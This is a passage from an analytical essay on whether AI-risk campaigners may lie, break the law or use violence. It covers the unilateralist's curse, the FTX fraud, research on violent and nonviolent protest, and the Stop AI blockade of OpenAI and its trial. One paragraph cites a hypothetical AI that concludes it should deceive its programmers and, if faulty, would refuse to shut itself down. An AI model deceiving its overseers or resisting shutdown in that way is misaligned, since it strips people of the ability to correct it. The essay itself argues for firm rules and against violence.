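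The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the problem does not affect all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that perfectly rational people would avoid it by adjusting their estimates, but doubt that real people can do the necessary calculations.

Deference also has drawbacks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Existing institutions may also be biased. If no international law covers a subject, obeying national law only recreates the problem among countries, because the most optimistic country will go ahead. It is also unclear who should vote, since two of the three people able to act might be in favour while millions who would bear the consequences are against.

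*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, defends mavericks by pointing to a concession in the original paper. Bostrom and colleagues admit that conformity might not have had good results overall if everyone had practised it throughout history. They suggest that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a push towards independent action helped. This is a fair defence of leaking and dissent, but it doesn't apply well to violence, because a killing takes the decision away from other people, while Ellsberg's leak helped the public reach its own conclusions.

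The mathematics does not always favour caution, either. If ten governments all had to ratify a good AI treaty, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty would fail 65 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of veto as the same problem in reverse.

### Lying for a good cause

Most people who worry about AI will never consider violence, but they may well be tempted to exaggerate. A campaigner who thinks the risk of extinction is 20 percent might tell a legislator that extinction is certain, to get the legislator's attention.

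Such a lie needs much less justification than a killing. Woollard thinks saving one person from a year of torture would justify an ordinary lie, so hardly anyone but a strict absolutist would object to a single lie that really would prevent extinction. The case against lying for a cause is that campaigners need people to believe them repeatedly, and they seldom know which lie will be discovered.

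In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky describes people who urged him to lie about the future of AI to win more support. He thinks they had no idea of the risks. A liar has to protect the lie from every fact that might expose it and every method people use to find things out, and this often leads to more lies. Hooker makes a similar point about breaking rules. Even if the chance of getting caught is low, the loss of trust would usually do so much harm that an honest calculation would have come out against breaking the rule.

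Exaggeration also misleads the campaigner's allies, who choose their tactics partly by what they hear about the size and timing of the danger. Someone who hears that extinction is certain within two years may give up on legislation that still had time to work. Sharing evidence, the first remedy for the unilateralist's curse, also fails if people distort the evidence.

The best-known fraud connected to a cause of this kind took place at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. FTX had let his trading firm use billions of dollars of its customers' money, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year after the collapse.

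On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, effective altruists published a forum post titled "We must be very clear: fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable." Another, titled "How could we have avoided this?", followed two days later. Both linked to Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which was then 14 years old. The argument for firm rules was therefore well known in the movement before the fraud, which suggests that knowing it is not enough to keep everyone honest.

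FTX is weaker evidence about moral reasoning than people sometimes assume. Bankman-Fried denied defrauding anyone, so he never confessed to believing that the good he would do justified the theft. He may have wanted the money and status for himself. Yudkowsky would expect the two motives to be hard to tell apart, but that means the case can't support his theory over a simpler one about greed. One exposed fraud also can't show how often such schemes fail, since the successful ones stay secret. The case does show how far the damage can spread. Customers lost access to their savings, charities lost money they were counting on, and many people who had done nothing wrong had to defend a movement they had joined to help others.

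### What the catastrophic-risk premise leaves in doubt

An advocate of drastic action can reply that these warnings are about uncertainty, which the assumption of catastrophic risk removes. If AI really may kill everyone, the person who thinks so is not deluded.

Assuming catastrophic risk removes doubt about the danger but not about any tactic, and it gives no reason to trust the judgement of the person who chose the tactic. An attacker who is right about superintelligence could still be wrong about how the public, the police and other AI companies would respond.

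A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this doubt can be. Suppose 10,000 people, all of whom judge the danger correctly, each consider committing a serious crime to prevent it. In 100 of these cases the crime would help, and 90 of those 100 people recognise this. In the other 9,900 cases it would do harm, but 5 percent of those people, or 495, become convinced that it would help. Only 90 of the 585 people who are convinced, about 15 percent, are right, even though people judge correctly in at least 90 percent of both kinds of case.

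A consequentialist might still accept those odds because, as in the expected-value formula, high stakes outweigh the direct harm of the mistaken crimes. The argument for a firm rule succeeds only if mistaken crimes also raise the risk of catastrophe. If each one raises it by as much as a helpful crime lowers it, the 495 mistakes outweigh the 90 successes by more than five to one, however high the stakes. So consequentialists who distrust their own judgement still need evidence that mistaken crimes raise the risk before they adopt a firm rule.

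Certainty about the danger can make people's judgement worse. When Krueger wrote that it was "simply a fact" that AI poses unacceptable risks, a commenter replied that people with dangerous ideologies also regard their core beliefs as facts. The commenter did not think that campaigners for a pause in AI development held such an ideology, but wanted them to have better reasons for denying it.

### Should people discuss the question openly?

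In a 2023 forum debate, one participant argued that people who expect extinction ought to discuss violence, though the participant was not calling for it. The participant reasoned that anything that prevents or slows such a disaster has a high expected value, so refusing to discuss violence is inconsistent with believing that everyone may die.

Someone replied that nobody in the discussion knew enough to say whether a given measure would raise or lower the risk, and recommended modesty. This person thought, for example, that environmentalists who opposed nuclear power had made climate change worse. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky had discussed the question several times, on Twitter and on podcasts.

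The argument for modesty is a reason not to act alone, but not a reason to stay silent. People who don't trust their own judgement need others to correct it, and sharing reasons is the first remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose. Someone who has privately decided that violence is necessary may never hear the best objections if everyone else avoids the subject.

Public discussion also carries a risk, because it reaches more people who might act. If it cuts each person's chance of error from 10 to 5 percent but raises the number of potential actors from ten to twenty, the chance that somebody acts falls only from 65 to 64 percent. Bostrom and colleagues also note that spreading information can itself be the dangerous step. These are good reasons not to discuss targets and methods, but much weaker reasons not to discuss whether violence is ever right, particularly since opponents already taunt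 believers with that question in public.

### Can a useful rule bind someone who is sure of an exception?

A person who keeps a rule only because it is useful seems to have no reason to keep it when breaking it would clearly be more useful. Yudkowsky considers a subtler version of this objection, in which someone who knows about corrupted hardware and black-swan bets includes them in the calculation. If robbing a bank still comes out as right, that person seems to have no reason not to rob it.

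He answers that the corrected calculation comes from the same unreliable mind. He imagines programmers building an AI whose goals are unfinished. They would want it to shut itself down if it ever concluded that it should deceive them, because that conclusion would probably mean it was faulty. They would not want it to reconsider first, since a faulty system would probably decide against shutting down. He also observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always seem to argue for weaker rules. If they were correcting honest mistakes, some would end up with stricter rules.

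LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* gives another reason, which applies even to a person who calculates perfectly. Some opportunities to break a rule exist only because people expect others to keep it. A murderer confesses a plan to a priest only if he trusts the priest not to testify, so if priests made exceptions, murderers would soon stop confessing to them. In the same way, an AI company will show its systems to outside safety researchers only if it expects them not to sabotage what they see. If the company had known that a researcher was willing to sabotage its systems, it would not have given them access, however certain they were that sabotage would help.

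These are good reasons to adopt a rule and to distrust the feeling of being sure, but they don't prove that breaking the rule is always a mistake. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether he can endorse injunctions that hold in every possible state of knowledge. His hard case is the sinking, during the Second World War, of the Norwegian ferry *Hydro*, which was carrying heavy water that Germany needed for its nuclear research. When a watchman discovered the saboteurs on board, one of them, Knut Haukelid, told him they were hiding from the Gestapo, and the watchman let them stay. Haukelid thought about warning him, decided that doing so might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. Eighteen people died in the sinking. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb even if the ferry had not been sunk, yet he can't criticize what Haukelid did.

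Haukelid had a safeguard that a lone attacker lacks. He was a soldier in an occupied country, and his superiors in London had considered whether destroying the heavy water was worth the lives it would take, and had approved the sinking. They may have been wrong, but the decision did not depend on his judgment alone.

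## Does legitimacy affect whether a tactic succeeds?

The consequentialist case for a firm rule against serious crimes depends on whether mistaken crimes make catastrophe more likely. That is partly a question for political science and psychology. Researchers have compared violent and peaceful movements, measured how protests change elections, and tested how people react to extreme tactics. Their results bear directly only on perceived legitimacy.

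### Campaigns against governments

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a region. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its goal within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the outcome. By that test, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

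Stephan and Chenoweth attribute the difference partly to perceived legitimacy. They argue that nonviolence makes a campaign look more legitimate at home and abroad, so more people join it and the government loses supporters it depends on. A government can easily justify shooting at armed rebels, but attacking unarmed people often increases sympathy for them. Soldiers and officials also have less to fear from changing sides if the campaign isn't trying to kill them.

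Their tests support only parts of this account. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, they estimate that nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. But they had expected nonviolence to make security forces more likely to defect, and they found no statistically significant effect. They also didn't measure whether anybody regarded a campaign as rightful. People may stay out of an armed rebellion because they think it is wrong or because they fear being shot, and the success rates would be the same in either case.

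A movement can apparently benefit from avoiding violence even if its members have no moral objection to it. Stephan and Chenoweth say that the vast majority of people in nonviolent struggles were not committed to nonviolence on principle.

Peaceful campaigns have since become less successful, though they still succeed more often than violent ones. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 and found similar averages for the whole period. About 51 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. But since 2010, fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 percent of violent ones have succeeded.

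Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements themselves. In the 1990s, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 percent of a country's population at its peak, but since 2010 the figure has been 1.3 percent. Organisers rely more on marches, which they can arrange quickly online, and less on strikes, which do more to disrupt a government. More than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s also had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades. Governments sometimes infiltrate movements to provoke such violence, because it gives them an excuse to crack down.

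### Missing failures and hidden violence

Critics object that the lists of campaigns leave out many peaceful failures. If police break up a peaceful movement in its first week, historians may never hear of it, whereas a failed armed rebellion makes the news. Stephan and Chenoweth call this the major limitation of their study. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq later identified 13 South American campaigns that he thought they should have included. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded.

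In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) tested how much such omissions matter. He reran the eight main statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, and in three of them nonviolence had no statistically significant advantage. In another model, which used the 134 campaigns with complete data, the advantage was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was usually enough to make it insignificant.

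These four models are a hard test because they adjust for the number of participants. If nonviolence works by attracting bigger crowds, as Chenoweth and Stephan argue, this adjustment hides part of its effect. When Dworschak left out crowd size, the advantage of nonviolence became larger and less sensitive to missing cases, though some unmeasured difference between the campaigns could still explain it. He concludes that the statistics are not robust, but he doesn't claim that violence works better.

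The gap in the raw success rates is harder to explain by missing cases alone. Chenoweth's 51 percent would fall to 26 percent only if the list had missed nearly one peaceful failure for every peaceful campaign it includes. The list probably omits violent failures as well. Stephan and Chenoweth took most of their violent cases from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so armed groups whose members went to prison after their first attack would be missing, as would most lone attackers.

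A second objection is that many of the successful movements were not really peaceful. About 40 percent of the nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth's data had a violent flank, a group within or alongside the movement that used violence. Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, separated out campaigns that used "unarmed violence", such as rioting, and added omitted cases going back to 1800. He found that 61 percent of the campaigns with unarmed violence succeeded, compared with 48 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and a smaller share of the fully violent ones.

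| Data | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Stephan and Chenoweth, 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| Chenoweth, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Chenoweth, since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |
| Anisin, from 1800 | 48% | 30% if fully violent, 61% if unarmed |

Anisin's figures are good evidence against the claim that any violence ruins a movement. They don't show that movements gain by rioting, because a crowd large and angry enough to riot may have been more likely to win anyway. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021) reply to Anisin in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*. They call a number of his points valuable but also disagree with him.

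Comparisons of this kind are also less reliable when movements change their methods. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that many recent civil wars began when governments fired on peaceful protesters. Syria's did in 2011. If researchers record such a case only as a failed violent campaign, they blame violence for a failure that began with peaceful protest. And if people tend to take up arms where peaceful methods are hopeless, violent campaigns will fail more often even if violence doesn't reduce their chances. Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns still do better after allowing for the type of government, its military strength and its use of repression. Allowing for these factors helps, but researchers can't measure everything that rebels knew about their chances.

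### How often terrorism works

Terrorist groups are a closer comparison to the attack on Altman's home than rebel armies are. In his 2006 article "Why Terrorism Does Not Work", the political scientist Max Abrahms examined the 28 organisations that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist groups since 2001, and identified 42 policy aims among them. The groups had achieved three of those aims, or 7 percent. Groups that mostly attacked civilians did worse than groups that mostly attacked soldiers and police.

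Abrahms attributes this to how people infer an opponent's motives. When a group kills civilians, the public tends to conclude that the group wants to destroy their society, whatever its stated demands. The government then sees little point in making concessions. If he is right, someone who firebombs an executive's house to get an AI treaty would have trouble convincing people that a treaty is all they want.

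The sample makes terrorism look somewhat less effective than it is, because a group that won its struggle and became a government decades earlier wouldn't be on the State Department's list. A low success rate doesn't prove that the same groups would have done better by peaceful means. Stephan and Chenoweth report that Abrahms himself thought groups choose terrorism because it is still more effective than nonviolent resistance.

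Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay offered as counterexamples the American revolutionaries, the founders of the Soviet Union, and former members of the Weathermen, a violent American group of the 1970s, some of whom later got good university jobs. Someone replied that Yudkowsky had limited his claim mainly to states with functioning police, which excludes Russia in 1917. The American revolutionaries also had an army and a rival government. Of the three, the Weathermen are most like a small group attacking AI companies today, but the jobs its former members got don't show that the group achieved its political goals.

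### Rain, riots and votes

Protests can affect elections, but their effect is hard to isolate because people protest most where a cause is already gaining support. Researchers partly avoid this problem by comparing counties where it rained on the day of a protest with counties where it stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home, and there is no obvious reason it would otherwise change how a county votes months later. If the rainy and dry counties vote differently, the protest is a plausible cause.

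Omar Wasow used this method in "Agenda Seeding" (2020), a study of Black-led protest in the United States in the 1960s. After Martin Luther King was murdered in April 1968, riots broke out in many cities. Wasow estimated that violent protest moved white voters away from the Democrats, the party more closely associated with civil rights, and probably decided that year's presidential election. In *Do protests work?*, a review of protest research, Dickens (2025) gives the shift as 5.56 percentage points in one version of the analysis. The standard error is 2.48 points, so the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points.

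Wasow also found that the Democrats gained between 1.6 and 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests. That estimate does not use random variation in rainfall, and Dickens gives it little weight because those counties may already have been moving towards the Democrats.

Other studies that use the weather give better evidence that peaceful protest can help. Rain on the day of the 2009 Tea Party protests cut the Republican vote share in the 2010 midterm elections by about 1.5 points. As a check, the researchers tested rainfall on 627 other dates, and hardly any predicted the vote as well. A similar study of the Black Lives Matter protests failed the same kind of check, because the weather a month before the protests seemed to have nearly the same effect as the weather during them. Dickens left that study out when he combined the results.

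Dickens estimated an average gain of about 1.6 points from three nationwide peaceful protests. When he assumed that for each published study there was an unpublished one that found no effect, the average fell to 0.8 points and was barely significant. He discloses that he once donated to PauseAI's American branch, which organises protests, and that he would prefer to find that protests work.

The evidence that violent protest loses votes is thinner, because his review contains only one weather study of it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suspected publication bias, saying that nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protest works and no reviewer wants to approve one, but Anisin did publish such a paper. *Towards strategic rioting?*, an article about the debate, describes further work by the scholar Case, who presents evidence that rioting in the United States is more effective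 than nonviolent action.

Votes are also only one measure of success. Congress passed a major housing rights law within a week of King's murder, and the riots may have helped it pass sooner even as they cost the Democrats support. Campaigners for an AI treaty would need lasting support from voters, because governments would have to enforce the treaty for decades.

### Experiments on extreme tactics

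Experiments can measure perceived legitimacy more directly, because researchers can ask participants what they think of a tactic. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments for "The Activist's Dilemma" (2020). Participants learned about protests by groups such as animal rights or anti-abortion campaigners. In some versions the protesters did something moderate, and in others they did something harmful or very disruptive, such as blocking a highway or damaging property.

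Participants supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its cause less. This happened largely regardless of their earlier views. In three of the experiments, the researchers traced the effect to people judging the tactic immoral, feeling less connected to the protesters and then withdrawing their support. This is fairly direct evidence that moral disapproval reduces support for a movement. The dilemma in the title is that the same tactics can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

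An extreme protest can be worse for a movement than a moderate one without being worse than no protest at all. A 2021 review by Orazani and colleagues combined experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Nonviolent protests increased support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Violent protests had almost no average effect, and the margin of error allowed for a small gain or a small loss. These results may not apply outside the laboratory.

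One of Yudkowsky's commenters thought such experiments miss how violence works in practice, because successful violent organisations frighten people out of criticising them or turn public anger against their opponents. This is a reasonable objection to using the experiments to predict the course of a civil war. It matters less for a lone attacker, who has no organisation that could intimidate a whole country.

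A tactic's success also depends on its audience. *When Are Social Protests Effective?* (Shuman et al., 2023), a research review, concludes that nonviolent protest is good at mobilising people who already sympathise with a cause, while more disruptive protest can lead people who resist the cause to support a change in policy. Those who resist may just want the disruption to stop. Even peaceful protest can reduce support for a cause at first. According to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, protests for animals have had mixed effects on public opinion, often negative in the short term.

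### Do radicals help moderates?

A radical group that people dislike may still help its cause by making moderate groups look more reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in 2022 in two online experiments with about 2,800 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, which was either moderate or radical. When the second group used radical tactics, participants saw the first group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

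Chenoweth, however, reports that mostly peaceful movements with some armed violence tend to be less successful than movements that keep to nonviolence. The two results are compatible because Simpson and colleagues asked people what they thought of a moderate group, while Chenoweth looked at whether movements won. Violence at the edges of a movement gives the police a reason to arrest everyone, which an online experiment can't include. Government repression may then destroy the whole movement even while sympathy for the moderates grows.

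The effect also depends on people telling the groups apart. Participants in the experiments read clear descriptions of two separate organisations. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had posted on PauseAI's chat server. If people see him as a PauseAI follower, the attack makes the group look more extreme instead of less.

### Fair procedure and willingness to obey

Legitimacy also matters to governments, which need people to obey their laws. In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, then interviewed 804 of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people who regarded the police and courts as legitimate said they obeyed the law more often, and that their view of legitimacy predicted their behaviour better than their fear of getting caught did. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether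 they felt fairly treated, even when the decision went against them. Fair treatment included a chance to state their case, neutral decisions and respect.

A government that restricted AI would have a practical reason to care about legitimacy. Inspectors can't watch every computer, so they would depend on engineers to report violations and on companies to disclose what they were building. If engineers thought the rules were an arbitrary favour to one company, they would probably report less.

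But Tyler's interviews relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour and concerned everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting. Law-abiding people may also be more inclined to think well of the police, in which case trust does not cause their obedience. In a 2017 review, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep found a consistent association between perceived fairness and compliance but little proof that fairer treatment causes people to obey. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake has much stronger reasons to break a rule than someone who drops litter. A fair process might win over many of its staff but have little effect on its directors, whom the government would still have to threaten with penalties.

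### From other movements to AI

Most of these studies concern goals very different from a halt to AI development. A campaign can bring down a government by persuading enough soldiers, officials and workers in one country to stop obeying it. Campaigners against superintelligence have to get several rival countries to change their policies and keep the new ones in place. The American civil rights movement had more in common with a campaign for AI regulation, because it sought new laws from an existing government, but Stephan and Chenoweth left it out of their data.

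Some of the mechanisms might still apply. AI companies depend on the cooperation of engineers, investors, chip suppliers and officials, and many of these people would presumably find it easier to side with a peaceful movement than with one that threatened them. Recruiting enough people would be difficult, since even the reduced average of 1.3 percent of the population would mean more than four million people in the United States.

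Direct evidence about violence against AI companies is harder to interpret. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes the attack on Altman's home as one step in a slow rise in anti-technology violence over about fifteen years. A shooting in Indianapolis a few days earlier was reportedly linked to a dispute over a data centre. Lubrano says researchers have no comprehensive global database of such attacks and have often misclassified them, for example by treating the Unabomber, an American who waged a bombing campaign against technology, as an environmentalist. Without a reliable list, nobody can calculate how often these attacks achieve anything.

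Lubrano also reports that some people online sympathised with Altman's attacker and that someone suggested repeating the attack every night. The suspect allegedly wrote that he wanted to set an example for others who might kill. Such an attack could inspire a few imitators while turning most of the public against the cause, and online comments don't show how common either reaction is. The September 2026 polls that found widespread fear of AI don't show this either, because they measured opinions about AI, not the attack. To find out whether the attack changed opinions about AI, pollsters would need to have asked the same questions before and after it, or to tell only some respondents about it and compare their answers with the others'.

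A heavy-handed response could backfire. Lubrano warns that if officials treat peaceful critics of AI as a security threat, they may strengthen the extremists' claim that nobody will listen. Most opposition to data centres has been nonviolent, and much of it concerns the harm they do to society and the environment.

### Accepted and wrong, rejected and right

Even perfect evidence about public reactions would not show which tactics are legitimate. In 1961, the Freedom Riders, black and white activists who travelled together on interstate buses, defied segregation in bus stations across the American South. Their cause was just, and the Supreme Court had already ruled that such segregation was illegal, but a Gallup poll that year found that 61 percent of Americans disapproved of them and 22 percent approved.

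Illegitimate tactics can also succeed. Dickens mentions a study by McVeigh and colleagues that associated Ku Klux Klan activity with long-term gains for the Republican Party in the counties where the Klan was most active. The study can't prove that the Klan caused the gains, but even if it did, its campaign of racial terror would be no more acceptable. Similarly, a government that secretly provokes a peaceful movement into violence may win public support for crushing it, but only because the public doesn't know what the government did.

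The evidence applies to actual legitimacy only to the extent that people can recognise it. Open hearings and consistent rules tend to make an authority look fair, and they also give people some real protection against it. In such cases, a government that wants the benefits of being seen as legitimate has a practical reason to be legitimate. That reason is weaker when the government can act in secret or control what people hear.

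To test whether legitimacy itself affects success, apart from public perception, researchers would have to compare acts that the public accepts equally but that differ in how legitimate they actually are. They would first need a moral argument to decide which acts were legitimate.

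## When may protesters break the law over AI risk?

Civil disobedience falls between lawful advocacy and violence. A group that blocks an office door breaks the law and imposes on people without their consent, but it injures nobody, and its members usually wait for the police. One such protest against an AI company led to a jury trial and a jail sentence in San Francisco.

### Persuasion and rescue

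John Rawls gave the standard account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defines it as public, nonviolent and conscientious, and sees it as a way to tell the majority that it is violating principles of justice it accepts. Protesters therefore have to act openly, because they can't appeal to the majority in secret, and without violence, because injuring people would obscure the appeal. They also accept arrest and punishment, which shows that they are sincere and respect the legal system as a whole.

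An act can fit this definition and still be unjustified. Rawls adds that the injustice should be substantial and clear, and that lawful appeals should already have failed. He also worries that if several groups with equally good grievances broke the law at once, they could destroy respect for it. His account is for a nearly just democracy, and he accepts that people living under a tyranny may do much more.

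The philosopher Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that these conditions leave out much justified resistance. Americans who hid fugitive slaves acted in secret and tried to avoid punishment. If they had acted openly, slaveholders would have recaptured the people they were hiding. Delmas calls resistance "uncivil" when it is covert, evasive, violent or deliberately offensive, and she defends some of it. Philosophers often say that people should obey the law because of duties of fairness and a duty to help others in serious danger. Delmas replies that the same duties sometimes require people to break the law. She still expects resisters to respect other people's interests and avoid needless harm.

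Rawls's protester breaks the law to persuade people, whereas someone who hides a fugitive does so to rescue a particular person. A campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone may more naturally see their own lawbreaking as rescue. But a duty to help people in danger supports an unlawful act only if the act helps them, and chaining a door may not help.

### Which conditions does catastrophic risk relax?

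Assuming catastrophic risk relaxes the condition of last resort more than any other. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance each year that AI will cause a catastrophe. If campaigners had to spend five years on lawful lobbying before they could block a door, the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be about 18 percent. Rawls allows that in some extreme cases there may be no duty to try only lawful means first. However, campaigners can lobby and blockade in the same year, so the danger doesn't excuse them from lobbying.

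The premise also helps meet the requirement of a serious wrong. Rawls was thinking mainly of violations of basic liberties, but exposing everyone to a substantial risk of death without their agreement is plausibly at least as bad. The premise doesn't make the wrong *clear*, though, because assuming the danger for the sake of argument doesn't convince a protester's fellow citizens that it exists. A civil rights marcher could ask white Americans to live up to principles they already professed, but someone who blocks an AI company's door usually has to change people's minds about the facts first.

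Protesters have much less reason to give up openness, because a secret blockade would persuade nobody. An engineer who leaks evidence of danger has more reason to act in secret, because the company could stop the leak if it knew in advance. Delmas's account fits this case better than Rawls's.

A protester who waits for the police and accepts punishment gives other people some reassurance that the lawbreaking has limits. This may still seem wasteful when time is short, since the protester can do little campaigning from prison. Accepting punishment also doesn't show that the protester is right, because people go to prison for false beliefs too.

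Assuming that AI poses a catastrophic risk gives no new reason to relax the ban on violence. An attack on a person needs the same justification whether or not the attacker calls it civil disobedience.

### The blockade of OpenAI

Stop AI is a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent international ban on AI development. On 22 February 2025, its members chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, according to the public broadcaster KQED. The San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* gives the prosecutors' account of what followed. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property but could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters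 refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. Prosecutors charged her with trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot, all of them misdemeanours. She and her two co-defendants, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, readily admitted that they had blocked the doors. They wanted a trial because it would make a jury of ordinary people consider whether AI might cause human extinction.

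Kaufmyn planned to plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent something worse. In November 2025, a member of the defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was onstage at a San Francisco theatre. Kaufmyn had often cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us", and wanted him to testify about the danger. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that the court quashed the subpoena in December. She told reporters she hoped to reissue it.

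By then Kirchner had vanished. He missed a court hearing on 21 November, and OpenAI locked down its offices the same day because of threats the authorities believed he had made. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and that it feared he might get a weapon. He was the former leader David Krueger had called AI companies to warn them about.

Kaufmyn therefore became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* reports that the jury found her guilty on all four counts in June 2026. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with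 a business because of First Amendment issues. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

She went to jail on 14 August, aged 69. Democracy Now! describes her as apparently the first person jailed for protesting against AI development. She is more likely the first to serve a sentence for it, because police had already held Reichstadter in the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI.

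### Did the jury consider necessity?

The jury probably did consider necessity, though the public record doesn't prove it. A judge can refuse to let a jury consider the defence if the evidence for it is too weak. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jurors did not accept that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law, which implies that they weighed the defence. Judge Begert also let Russell testify, and his evidence would have had little bearing on whether she was trespassing. But a judge can hear such evidence and still refuse to instruct the jury on necessity, and the District Attorney's announcement of the verdict doesn't mention the defence.

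California's standard jury instruction lists six things that a defendant has to prove, each to the standard of more likely than not.

- The defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil. Extinction is certainly harm enough. But Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that she saw a credible risk of it within one to three years, and courts usually expect an emergency to be much closer than that.
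- The defendant had no adequate legal alternative. This was probably her weakest point, because the police had offered her a legal place to protest a few feet away. After her sentencing she said that Stop AI was turning its attention to the legislators in City Hall, since "they're the ones that need to stop those companies." She could answer that lawful protest hadn't stopped the companies, but neither had the blockade.
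- The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided. She could probably prove this. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety", but her office reported no injuries and the building was closed.
- The defendant actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm. Kaufmyn plainly believed in the danger. Before the trial, though, she said she was "just focused on getting the message out", which is a different aim from physically stopping OpenAI.
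- A reasonable person would have believed the same. Russell's testimony could help to show that her fear of AI was reasonable. It could not show that chaining a closed office would prevent extinction.
- The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency. A retired teacher meets this condition easily. An AI engineer who sabotaged a system that he had helped to build might not.

The blockade was symbolic, and it did little damage partly because nobody was at work. These facts make it look like civil disobedience in Rawls's sense, but they also weaken the necessity defence. That defence is for people who break the law to prevent harm directly, such as a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. A protester who hopes to persuade the public, which may then persuade Congress, is too far from the result to qualify.

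A federal appeals court turned this into a general rule in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about people who occupied a tax office to protest American policy in El Salvador. It held that necessity never excuses people who break one law to protest something else, partly because they can always lobby Congress instead. The ruling doesn't bind California's courts when they apply state law, but its reasoning fits Stop AI, which has no objection to laws against trespassing.

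### What happened to climate protesters

Climate protesters have tried similar defences for years. In 2016 Ken Ward closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State. His trial judge wouldn't let him argue necessity, but in 2019 a state appeals court ruled that the jury should have heard the defence. His act was closer to a rescue than Kaufmyn's, since closing a valve can stop some oil. On this reasoning, the most harmless protests have the weakest legal defence, which is awkward for anyone who wants protesters to do as little damage as possible.

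English judges have often stopped juries from considering such arguments. In October 2023, two young supporters of the climate group Just Stop Oil sprayed orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic library building in Oxford. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), the judge ruled before their trial that they could not argue that convicting them would disproportionately limit their rights, or that they believed the owner would have consented. A jury still had to decide whether they had committed the offences, and they received suspended sentences in September 2026. In Just Stop Oil's *Writing from HMP Styal*, another supporter describes representing herself at trial and pleading necessity and self-defence. She told the jury about global temperatures and the fears of the climate scientists who taught her.

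Ruling out a defence does not guarantee a conviction. Real Media reports that prosecutors accused six doctors and nurses of causing £200,000 of damage in a climate protest in July 2022. The judge withdrew all their legal defences, yet after two days the jury could not agree on a verdict, perhaps because some jurors sympathised with the defendants. The opposite seems to have happened in San Francisco, where the jury heard a leading scientist explain the danger and convicted anyway. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans."

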